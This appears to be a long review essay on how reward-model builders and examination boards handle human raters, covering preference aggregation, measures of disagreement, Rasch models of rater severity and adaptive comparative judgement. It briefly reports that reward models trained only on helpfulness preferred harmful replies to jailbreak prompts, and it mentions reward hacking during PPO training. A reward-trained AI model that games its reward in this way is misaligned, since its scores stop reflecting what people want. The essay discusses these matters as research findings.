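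Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do so, but a company that trains on its customers' votes might have to worry about it.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users and lowers value by 1 unit for each, but is worth 10 units to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grants adds 1.2 units per user on average but loses 80% of the comparisons. They proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But counting intensity is also risky because it gives more power to people with extreme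 preferences.

They also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. In a public Anthropic dataset, half the comparisons favor the more helpful reply and half favor the more harmless one. They gave reward models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

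Their alternative predicts a distribution of values for each answer instead of one score. In the best version, judging each answer by the bottom end of its distribution cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this adjustment, the same model's rate of harmful choices was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's. Here, though, the developer knew which instruction applied to each comparison and could have trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

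Even a perfect summary of the votes doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) point out that standard training tends to produce the majority's favorite almost every time. They propose giving each user several varied answers to choose from. They prove that, with the right policy, at least two-thirds of users on average will prefer one of two offered answers to any single competing answer, and that offering three raises this to three-quarters. This represents minority tastes without identifying anyone's type, but it gives users more to read.

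Pluralism is less convincing when one side is wrong. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer with a dangerous drug dose because it reads well, a developer shouldn't train a chatbot to satisfy that preference. Developers also shouldn't treat a consistent misreading of the instructions as a difference in values. They have to decide which disagreements to respect, so they first need to know what kind of disagreement each one is.

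### What single votes can't reveal

One anonymous vote per rater doesn't show why the votes are split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that produce a 50–50 vote. Every rater might waver at random, half might firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone might see a tie and flip a coin because the form requires a choice. More votes of the same kind would only confirm the split.

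Asking the same rater twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by a number τ, which is 0 when all raters have the same chance of choosing A and 1 when they are firmly split down the middle. It equals twice the gap between how often different raters disagree and how often raters disagree with themselves:

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

In the firm split, different raters disagree half the time and no rater contradicts their own earlier vote, so τ is 1. In random wavering, both rates are one half, so τ is 0. The tied case also gives 0, and distinguishing it from wavering requires letting raters declare a tie or abstain. The formula assumes that a rater's two votes are independent given their stable preference. If raters remember their first vote, τ will look too high.

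The study mentioned earlier shows why both disagreement rates matter. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If different people had disagreed 40% of the time, τ would be 0.16, and most of the disagreement would have come from individuals wavering. If they had disagreed 32% of the time, none of the disagreement would have reflected lasting differences between them.

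Repeated comparisons show how much lasting disagreement there is, but not which tastes go together, such as whether people who prefer brief recipes also prefer brief legal advice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that binary choices can mix subgroups together so that they can't be separated without further structure or richer feedback. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Recording who made each choice can provide the same information if one person judges all three pairs of three answers, because consistent choices then form a ranking.

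If each judgment is linked to the rater who made it, a developer can fit a mixture model of rater types. The developer starts with a guess at the types, estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each one, refits each type's preferences using those probabilities, and repeats. One type might consist of people who value brevity, and another of people who misunderstood the guidelines, so someone still has to read the answers the types disagree about to find out what separates them.

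Developers should keep rater IDs and stop assuming that raters who often disagree with the majority are unreliable. The 3,600 judgments suggested earlier for detecting cycles include repeats by the same raters and votes by different raters, so developers can also use them to estimate average τ to within about 0.05. Collecting another 1,000 judgments with a tie option would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from forced choices. If τ is near zero, pooling is fine, apart from the stretched and compressed gaps. If τ is large, developers should compare reward models trained on different groups of raters before deciding whether to combine them.

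It can be proved that a rater's severity cancels out of a comparison and that linked or repeated judgments are needed, so there is a strong case for recording who judged what. The case for adding rater parameters to a reward model is weaker, because the clearest gains come from ranking images with unreliable raters, and a developer who screens raters well may gain very little.

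## Many-facet Rasch models of severe and lenient raters (1989)

A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but it affects the scores when they rate each answer separately. If different people rate different answers, each score depends partly on who gave it, which the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) calls the "luck of the draw". In 1989 John Michael Linacre, a psychometrician at the University of Chicago, published a model that estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of the work, so that examiners can subtract the severity.

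### Halo, severity and central tendency

By then, psychologists had been describing raters' habits for about 70 years. Saal, Downey and Lahey trace the main ones in *Rating the Ratings* (1980). In 1920 Edward Thorndike described halo, the tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which makes scores for separate qualities rise and fall together. In 1922 Kingsbury described high raters, low raters, and raters who were afraid of making distinctions. By 1931 other researchers had named the high raters lenient and the low ones severe. The fear of making distinctions became known as central tendency, or centrality, which means avoiding both ends of the scale.

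These habits proved hard to measure. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of measuring halo and three of measuring severity. The most popular measure of severity compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, so raters who gave high scores to good answers counted as lenient. Measures of halo have a similar problem. Scores for accuracy and clarity may be correlated because the rater didn't separate them, or because writers who understand a subject explain it better.

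Severity may also depend on the task. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had people rate performance in two jobs. Raters who showed halo or used a narrow range of ratings in one job tended to do so in the other, but severity did not carry over. A rater who is severe about code might therefore be lenient about poems.

### Linacre's equation

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give the equation. A facet is anything that systematically affects the score, here the answer, the criterion and the rater. If an answer has quality $q$, the criterion has difficulty $c$ and the rater has severity $s$, then the log-odds of getting category $k$ instead of the category below it are

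$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = q - c - s - t_k$$

The threshold $t_k$ measures how hard it is to move from category $k-1$ to $k$. All four quantities are in logits. "Contains no factual errors" might be a difficult criterion and "is written in English" an easy one.

With two categories, pass and fail, and a criterion of difficulty 0, the many-facet model is the Rasch model from the previous section. A severe rater (+1) has a 38% chance of passing an answer of quality 0.5, while a lenient rater (−1) has a 73% chance of passing a worse answer, of quality 0.

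The same reversal happens on a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5:

| Answer and rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.5, severe rater | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% | 1.2 |
| Quality 0, lenient rater | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |

A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the worse answer higher. Such mistakes largely average out over many answers if raters are assigned at random, but not if the severe rater happens to get most of the answers from one language model.

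### Linking the raters

To correct the scores, an examiner needs to know the raters' severity without already knowing the quality of the answers. The cancellation from the previous section also works in this direction. When two raters judge the same answer and only one passes it, the odds that it was the lenient one are

$$\frac{P(\text{lenient passes})\,P(\text{severe fails})}{P(\text{lenient fails})\,P(\text{severe passes})} = e^{s_{\text{severe}} - s_{\text{lenient}}}$$

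When only one of two raters with severities of 1 and −1 passes an answer, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that it was the lenient rater, regardless of the answer's quality. If both raters judge the same 100 answers of quality 0, they will disagree on about 60, which is enough to estimate the 2-logit difference in severity with a standard error of 0.4.

Two raters who scored none of the same answers can still be linked through a third who scored some of each rater's answers. The program that fits the model can put everything on one scale only if links like these connect all the raters. Linacre and colleagues warn against giving each judge just one test item to mark, because nobody can then tell a hard item from a severe judge. A developer makes the same mistake by having one rater score all the answers from the old model and another score all the answers from the new one.

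Their own example, an examination for laboratory technicians, shows that judges can be linked without rating any piece of work twice. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on 15 items. Three different judges each rated five of a candidate's items, in combinations that varied from candidate to candidate, so the candidates they shared linked all the judges.

The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, far more than chance would produce, even though all the judges had been thoroughly trained. One candidate with a raw score of 25 out of 45 received a measure of 0.43 logits, while another with 33 received 0.41. The correction for severity removed an eight-point lead, but each measure has a standard error of about 0.27, so it didn't show that the first candidate was better.

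Severity estimates also depend on the version of the model. When Linacre and colleagues gave each judge a separate set of thresholds, the most severe judge's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.90, and the estimate for a judge of exactly average severity rose to 0.41. They measured severity at the step from "average" to "above average", so a judge who was reluctant to give the top mark could look severe without being harsh elsewhere on the scale.

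### Infit and outfit

Severity is a constant habit, which the model can subtract. To find raters whose scores are erratic, psychometricians compare each score with the model's prediction. The difference is the residual, and dividing it by its expected standard deviation gives the standardized residual. Wright and Masters (1990), in *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*, describe two summaries. If $x$ is the score, $E$ its expected value and $V$ its variance, then for a rater with $N$ ratings

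$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{(x-E)^2}{V}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-E)^2}{\sum V}$$

Both average about 1 when the rater behaves as the model expects. A value of 1.2 means 20% more noise than expected, and a value below 1 means the ratings are too predictable.

Suppose a rater judges nine borderline answers, each with a 50% chance of passing, and one terrible answer with a 5% chance. Each borderline answer adds exactly 1 to the outfit sum, whatever the verdict. If the rater passes the terrible answer, it adds 19, and the outfit is 2.8. The infit is only 1.4, because it gives little weight to answers whose result was almost certain. A single slip can therefore produce a high outfit. A high infit usually means that the rater is erratic about ordinary answers too. *Diagnosing Misfit*, part of the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, calls high infit harder to fix than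 high outfit and a greater threat to measurement.

*Reasonable mean-square fit values* (Wright and Linacre, 1994) suggests a range of 0.4 to 1.2 for judged work when judges are encouraged to agree. Four of the 15 judges in the technicians' examination exceeded 1.2, and these noisy judges were also the most lenient or close to it. But *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* points out that the usual cut-offs don't seem to come from simulations. A developer can simulate ratings from the fitted model to see how high the values go by chance.

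### Severity that changes

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally severe all day. If severity instead rises by 0.1 logits an hour over an eight-hour shift, an answer of quality 0.5 that passes 62% of the time in the morning will pass only 43% of the time by the evening. This is drift. The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate severity for each session, or a slope over time:

$$s(t) = s_0 + bt$$

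Either version needs answers in random order or anchor items in every session. Otherwise, a rater who grows more severe looks the same as a rater who was given worse answers later.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes several other assumptions. It lets raters differ in consistency, lets discrimination change smoothly as a rater learns or tires, and lets each rating depend on the quality of the subject rated just before. The last feature could help show whether the runs of high scores in the Chinese entrance exam came from the previous essays or from afternoons when the rater was lenient. When essays are in random order, a rater's lenient afternoon raises the previous essay's score but not its quality. So if ratings rise with the previous essay's quality, as judged by other raters, that essay must be affecting them.

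These extra parameters require a lot of data. With a few dozen ratings per rater, a developer can estimate severity and perhaps one change in it, but not a curve.

### Is a second rating new evidence?

Statisticians objected that the many-facet model treats every rating as independent once the quality, difficulty and severity are known. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, point out that with enough raters, the model's estimate of a student's ability therefore appears perfectly precise, even if the student has answered only a few questions. More raters can establish how good those few answers were, but not how the student would do on others.

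The same applies when a developer wants to know how good a language model is. Suppose its answers vary around their average quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each rater adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. For $J$ answers with $R$ ratings each, the standard error of the model's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{1}{JR}}$$

Ten answers with ten ratings each give a standard error of 0.33, while 100 answers with one rating each give 0.14. Both designs use 100 ratings, so someone who treated the ratings in the first design as independent would report 0.14 for both.

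The hierarchical rater model has two stages. First, the student's ability and the item's difficulty determine an ideal rating, which a perfectly reliable and unbiased rater would give. Then each rater reports that rating with some bias and variability. In Florida mathematics tests, one rater had an estimated variability of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. That rater would give a middling answer its ideal rating only about half the time, while two others would almost always do so. The basic many-facet model assumes that all three are equally reliable.

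Patz and colleagues tested both models by simulating 500 students answering five questions, with three ratings per answer. The many-facet model's 95% intervals contained the true difficulty for only two of the five questions, while the hierarchical model's contained all five. They generated the data from the hierarchical model, so that model was bound to do well, but the result shows how misleading the simpler model's intervals can be when repeated ratings depend on one another.

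Linacre's reply, *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, argues that whether the many-facet model is right depends on what the raters are for. The model is right if they are independent experts with their own views of what the work deserves, because each additional rater then adds information. If they are meant to act as scoring machines that all produce the same number, another rating only checks whether they do. Linacre admits that real raters are told to be both.

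This reply is fairly convincing for reward data, because a developer who wants to know how much people like a particular answer learns something from each additional person. The objection is much stronger when developers rank whole language models. It also applies when one rater scores the same answer on several criteria, because the halo effect makes those scores depend on one another.

Neither side disputes that a second rater helps. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that rater effects made estimates of students' proficiency much less accurate and that double ratings restored some of that accuracy. But according to *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), from the Dutch testing institute Cito, neither modeling the raters nor trusting a single rating had been "very successful in practical applications".

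### Do rater errors predict accuracy?

Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, found almost no relationship between how accurate raters were and how much halo, severity or central tendency they showed. They combined ten studies, with 1,096 participants, that had measured both errors and accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, so the error measures explained about a quarter of one percent of the variance in accuracy. They recommended against using error measures as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

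Defenders of the many-facet model can answer that these were the crude measures Saal and colleagues had criticized. Distance from the midpoint depends on the quality of the work as well as the rater's severity, whereas the many-facet model compares raters on linked work. A severe rater can also rank every answer correctly, so severity shouldn't predict every kind of accuracy.

This answer justifies correcting for severity, but not using the correction to grade raters. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* defines severity as the standards a judge imposes, and those standards may be right. If most raters overlook invented facts, a rater who checks for them will look severe and may also fit the model poorly. Developers should read some of a flagged rater's work before discarding it, and should measure raters' accuracy on answers with known errors.

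### OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, an early demonstration of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 systems, including human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

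The raters did not agree especially well. On 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most scores were 7, so they would often agree by chance.

Three raters were generally lenient and three generally severe. Rater 10 was both severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale. The model detects this reluctance from the spacing of a rater's thresholds. On a three-category scale with thresholds of −2 and 2, an answer of quality 1 gets the middle category 71% of the time, compared with 35% if the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but the measure it uses is correct.)

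The adjustment changed the ranking. By average rating, a supervised model called T5 came first among the AI systems, followed by another supervised model and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

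That conclusion depends on where each fit of the model sets its zero. They fitted the model 19 times, once for each system. The zero in each fit is arbitrary, because adding 1 to the quality of every summary and 1 to the severity of every rater changes none of the predicted ratings. The software has to fix the zero somehow, and the paper doesn't explain how, or how they put the 19 fits on a common scale.

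Setting the average severity to zero in each fit would be a common choice, but it could leave rater bias in the adjusted scores. If two systems were equally good but one had raters who were half a logit more severe on average, both groups of raters would get an average severity of zero, and the system with the harsher raters would score half a logit lower. Setting average quality to zero in each fit would be no better, since every system would then have the same average quality.

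The fits would have roughly the same zero point if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions and each rater had been equally severe with every system. The paper reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. But if both conditions held, a severe rater lowered every system's average by about the same amount, so severity can't explain much of the change in ranking.

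Other explanations are at least as likely. One of the feedback-trained models had already moved up a place in an analysis with no rater parameters, perhaps because the logit scale stretches differences near the top, where most of the scores were. The separate fits also had little data, averaging about 330 ratings per system, or 22 per rater. Only about 20 summaries per system had a second rater to link the raters to one another.

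Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include all the systems in one model, with the system as an extra facet, but could not estimate it. This is probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system's value and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. They could avoid this by leaving out the extra facet, fitting all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then averaging the summaries' quality by system. Raters who scored several systems would give those systems a common zero point.

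They call their results a proof of concept. The evidence that the raters differed is reasonably good, but the evidence that the feedback-trained models were really the best is not. The four scores for each summary also tended to agree, which the authors take as support for a single scale of quality, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

### Calibrating a reward model to each rater

*PEBS* applies the same idea after training. It leaves the reward model alone and learns how each person converts its scores into ratings. If the reward model gives an answer the score $r$, the prediction for person $j$ is

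$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ measures the person's leniency, and the slope $\alpha_j$ measures how far apart the person rates answers that the reward model scores differently. Shrinkage pulls both toward the average, by an amount that depends on how much data the person supplied.

In the paper's figures for PRISM's 100-point ratings, offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and individual ratings vary around the prediction by about 23.5. If someone's six ratings average 20 points above the usual prediction, the method raises that person's offset by about 11 points. If the person had given 20 ratings with the same average, it would raise the offset by 16.

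The test covered 1,394 people. The table shows the root-mean-square error on ratings that the calibration had not seen.

| Calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| A separate line with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage cut the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. The reduction fell to 5.9% when the test ratings came from conversations not used in the calibration, while a competing method that groups people by learned prototypes achieved 8.1% on that test. Calibration made predictions worse for 28% of people. It also needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it made predictions worse overall.

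Most of the gain comes from adjusting the offsets, which only capture who gives high ratings and don't depend on the reward model. This adjustment alone cut the error by 7.5%, and it still produced a gain after the researcher shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the answers. Adjusting the slopes as well added about one percentage point, and only this step needs a reward model that can tell good answers from bad ones.

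Pair accuracy stayed at 68.3% because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two answers scores higher for a given person. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, mostly because of a minority of people. The paper attributes this to their unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one person judges both answers, so the improvement probably came from the slopes.

### When calibration fails

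The method's reported failures come from a different kind of experiment. HelpSteer2 does not include information on which rater gave each rating, so the paper treated the dataset's five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. It then trained several base models to predict coherence. Calibration reduced the prediction error by 42% for Phi-3, but raised it by 110% for Yi-1.5 and 171% for Llama 3.

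In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything. The slope is then very hard to estimate, because its sampling variance is

$$V(\hat\alpha_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j \operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error of a rating and $n_j$ is the number of ratings. If the spread of the scores falls by half, the variance of the slope quadruples. The paper treats the narrow spread only as a warning sign and doesn't claim that it caused the failures. When the same base models learned to predict verbosity instead, calibration improved the coherence predictions for all of them.

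The method was more dependable with real raters. It reduced the error for three reward models, including one built on a smaller Llama model, on both PRISM and the PluriHarms ratings. The failures are still a good reason to check the spread of the scores before fitting a slope to them.

### Does calibration help train a policy?

The paper also reports a brief PPO test in which training on the uncorrected reward collapsed as the policy moved away from the original model. Training on the calibrated reward did not collapse, and the difference was 2.16 points on a judge's reward scale.

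This result would be important if the calibration caused it, but a smaller slope could be a simpler explanation. The offsets don't affect the best policy, but shrinking the slope weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting, which is a well-known way to delay reward hacking. The natural control is to multiply the uncorrected reward by a constant, so that both rewards have the same spread, and see whether it still collapses.

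A second test relabeled preference pairs with the calibrated scores and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on people the policies had not seen rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But calibration can't reverse the order of two answers for one person, so if each pair came from one person, uncalibrated scores would produce the same labels. In that case, the gain may come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. Relabeling with the uncalibrated scores would show whether calibration contributed to the gain.

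### Collecting ratings that can be corrected

Developers who already mix the answers and keep rater IDs only need to distribute each language model's answers randomly across all raters. This takes almost no extra work and prevents the worst errors even if nobody fits a Rasch model. To correct for severity as well, they can link the raters with the anchor items suggested earlier for detecting context effects, provided that every rater sees the same ones. In a project with 10,000 ratings and ten raters, the 500 anchor ratings come to 50 per rater. Judging by the standard errors in the technicians' examination, that is enough to estimate each rater's severity to within about 0.2 logits, and comparing the first half of each rater's anchor ratings with the second would reveal a large drift in severity.

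Developers should fit all the ratings jointly, with one severity per rater unless the anchor items show that a rater's severity changes. Fitting takes minutes with free software. If one rater scores all the answers to a prompt, developers can instead subtract that rater's average for the prompt, but the scores then have no common zero.

Strong evidence shows that trained raters differ in severity, and simple arithmetic shows that these differences can reverse a ranking when raters are unevenly assigned to systems. There is much less evidence that correcting for severity improves a reward model. None of these studies trained one reward model on raw ratings and another on corrected ones, and with random assignment and thousands of ratings, the two models may differ little.

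## How examination boards and reward-model builders manage raters (1990s to 2026)

A many-facet Rasch model corrects ratings after raters have given them. Examination boards also control their examiners during marking. Since the 1990s, some boards have also had examiners compare scripts in pairs. Their researchers worked out how many comparisons a script needs, and found that an efficient way of choosing pairs can make the results look more reliable than they are. Reward-model builders now use some of the same controls, but rarely publish enough to show how well those controls work.

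### Comparison enters the examination system

In England, several boards set rival examinations in the same subject, so they need to know whether an A from one is worth the same as an A from another. Since 1996, they have investigated this by having examiners compare scripts from different boards, according to Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (2012). Alastair Pollitt, then a research director at Cambridge Assessment, promoted comparisons because they cancel out the judge's severity, the reason Andrich had given in 1978.

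In *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, Pollitt and Elliott (2003) consider that judges may honestly value scripts from their own syllabus more highly than other judges do. If most of the judges know one syllabus, the syllabus that fewer judges know will seem to have lower standards. Pollitt and Elliott recommend a "Home & Away" analysis to check for this preference. Reward-model builders could use the same check on raters from different countries or professions.

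In 2004, Pollitt proposed replacing some marking with comparisons. One obstacle was passing paper between judges. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a trial in which six judges sat at a round table comparing 20 portfolios of design work, and often had to wait for one another judge was reading. By 2009, the same project had put 357 portfolios on a website, where 28 judges, mostly teachers, made about 3,400 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

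To manage with so few, Pollitt's program chose pairs based on earlier results. He described this method, adaptive comparative judgment, in full in 2012. The program pairs scripts at random in the first round, then spends the next few rounds pairing scripts that have won equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimates every script's scale value, pairs scripts with similar values, and updates the estimates after each round.

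Close pairs are more useful because their results are harder to predict. If the better script wins with probability p, the statistical information in one comparison is p(1 − p), which is highest when the two are evenly matched. The 2009 program aimed for a gap of about 0.67 logits, at which the better script wins two times out of three and the comparison provides 89% of the maximum information. At a gap of three logits, a comparison would provide only 18%.

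Whitehouse and Pollitt tried the method on 564 geography essays for the examination board AQA. Each of 23 judges made 150 comparisons, or about 12 per essay. From the fourth round on, one essay from each pair stayed on the screen for the next comparison. This saves reading, but it may strengthen context effects because a judge sees the same essay twice in a row. They reported a reliability of 0.97, far higher than examiners usually achieve when marking essays.

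### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts. For paired comparisons, researchers usually report the scale separation reliability, or SSR:

$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scale values, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the 2009 trial, the SD was almost 3 logits and the typical standard error was 0.67, so the SSR was 0.95.

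The formula works only if the standard errors account for all the random error in the estimates. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that they don't under adaptive pairing. When the comparison results were random, so that the true reliability was zero, the SSR could still exceed 0.8.

As an extreme example, suppose 100 scripts are equally good and a coin flip decides every comparison. After one round, 50 scripts have won and 50 have lost. If the program then compared winners only with winners and losers only with losers, no loser would ever beat a winner and, by Ford's condition, the estimated gap between the two groups would be infinite. With random pairing, first-round losers would keep meeting first-round winners and would beat them half the time. After ten rounds, the first-round winners would have won about 59% of all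 comparisons between the two groups, including those in the first round, and the gap would be only about 0.4 logits. Real adaptive programs mix the groups more, but they still make too few of the comparisons that would correct early luck.

Bramley and Sylvia Vitello later tested the problem on real essays. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes how separate sets of examiners judged the same 150 English essays, one set using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The adaptive SSR was 0.97 and the random one 0.72. Bramley and Vitello also had examiners compare a subset of the essays in every possible pair, which let them measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched. Correcting for the stretch lowered the adaptive figure to 0.84. Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than it first seemed. The scores from random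 pairs correlated slightly better with outside measures.

A more worrying result came from the International Baccalaureate, where two teams judged the same Theory of Knowledge essays. The SSR was 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the teams' results correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies with the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. An inflated SSR could explain part of the gap for the essays. The teams may also have valued different qualities, which the SSR cannot detect because a preference shared within one team looks like a real difference between scripts.

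To solve this, the software company kept paired scripts at least 1.5 logits apart and ran at least 15 rounds before trusting the SSR. Bramley thought this sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. At 1.5 logits, a comparison provides 60% of the maximum information. Random pairs would average about 50% if the scripts' standard deviation were 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic. The advantage of adaptive pairing would be even smaller for chatbot answers to one prompt, which are often close in quality.

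Better estimation can also reduce the stretching. The usual correction moves each script's number of wins slightly toward half of its comparisons. Under adaptive pairing, this hardly affects even the best scripts, which win only about half the time because they meet one another. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) compares it with a correction that adds a fraction of an imaginary win and loss against every other script. Suppose a script wins 11 of its 20 comparisons but would beat 85% of randomly chosen opponents. At the paper's settings, the usual correction takes away 0.03 of a win and the alternative 0.21. In the paper's simulations, both worked well with random pairs, but only the alternative worked with Swiss pairing.

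Another solution is to compare new scripts only with scripts whose values are already fixed. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, used reference sets of 140 and 200 scripts. Raters first compare each new script with an average reference script, then with whichever reference script is closest to the new script's current estimate. Because the reference values are fixed, chance results can't stretch the scale. The method was as accurate as nearly random pairing and needed fewer comparisons. StepFun uses a simpler version when it judges each answer against one fixed reference answer. A full reference set could be worthwhile for a prompt that developers use repeatedly, but building one for every new prompt would take far more work than it saved.

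### How many comparisons does each script need?

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 49 assessments and found that a script needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If n comparisons are all evenly matched and the opponents' values are known, the standard error is 2/√n logits. If the scripts' true standard deviation is 1 logit, the reliability is then

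$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/n} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

This is 0.71 for ten comparisons, 0.90 for 36, and 0.2 for one. Most answers in reward data get only one comparison, so reward models depend heavily on pooling evidence from similar answers.

Researchers disagree about the right target. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 datasets from several disciplines. They concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and advise aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. The guideline of ten per item is easy to misread, because each comparison involves two items. A school that makes 1,000 comparisons of 100 scripts has made ten per script, but each script has appeared in 20 on average.

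Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41 appearances per item before trusting the SSR itself. In their simulations, with 41 appearances the SSR fell no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of cases, even in the hardest conditions they used for the guideline. Fewer comparisons may still produce good scores, but the researcher can't tell from the SSR. They also warn against relying on the SSR when the program chooses pairs adaptively, when raters have different standards of quality, or when the items' true variance is below 1. The last two conditions are probably common in reward data.

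Split-halves reliability is easier to apply to reward models. Researchers divide the judges into two random groups, fit a scale to each group's comparisons, correlate the two scales, and repeat with new random divisions. A developer could train one reward model on each half of the raters and correlate the score gaps they give to new pairs. Each model would have only half the data, so the correlation would understate the reliability of a model trained on all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), adjusts for this by raising a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82, although Kinnear and colleagues note that its justification comes from tests made up of separate questions. A high correlation would show that the scores don't depend much on which raters the developer hired, but not that the raters were right.

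### Training and monitoring examiners

Boards try to reduce disagreement between examiners before marking starts, through a process they call standardisation. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a procedure to maximize marking reliability. Senior examiners first agree on marks for a set of scripts. Other examiners practice on some of these scripts, then qualify by marking others closely enough to the agreed marks.

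During on-screen marking, the software mixes in more pre-scored scripts, called seeds, without identifying them. If an examiner strays too far from the agreed marks, a supervisor stops and retrains them, and others may re-mark their recent work. Some tests also use double marking, in which two people score an essay independently and a third decides the score if the first two scores differ by more than a set amount.

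After the marking season, AQA graded its examiners from A to E on their marking and administration, as Whitehouse and Pollitt explain. Examiners with an A, B or C could work again, those with a D needed more training first, and those with an E lost the job. For the geography comparisons, most judges attended a training day where they compared practice essays and discussed the results, while seven had a telephone briefing of about 40 minutes.

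These controls catch large errors more easily than small ones. If an examiner matches the agreed mark 75% of the time, the observed rate on 20 seeds has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a supervisor who acts on every dip will retrain many competent examiners.

In 1998, the language-testing researcher Sara Cushing Weigle found that training made essay raters more consistent with themselves but did not remove differences in how severely they marked. In 2018, Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, reported a 96% chance that candidates for one mathematics qualification would get the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them, but only a 52% chance for A-level English language and literature. Narrow grade boundaries account for part of that difference, but open-ended work is also harder to mark consistently, and most of what reward models score is open-ended.

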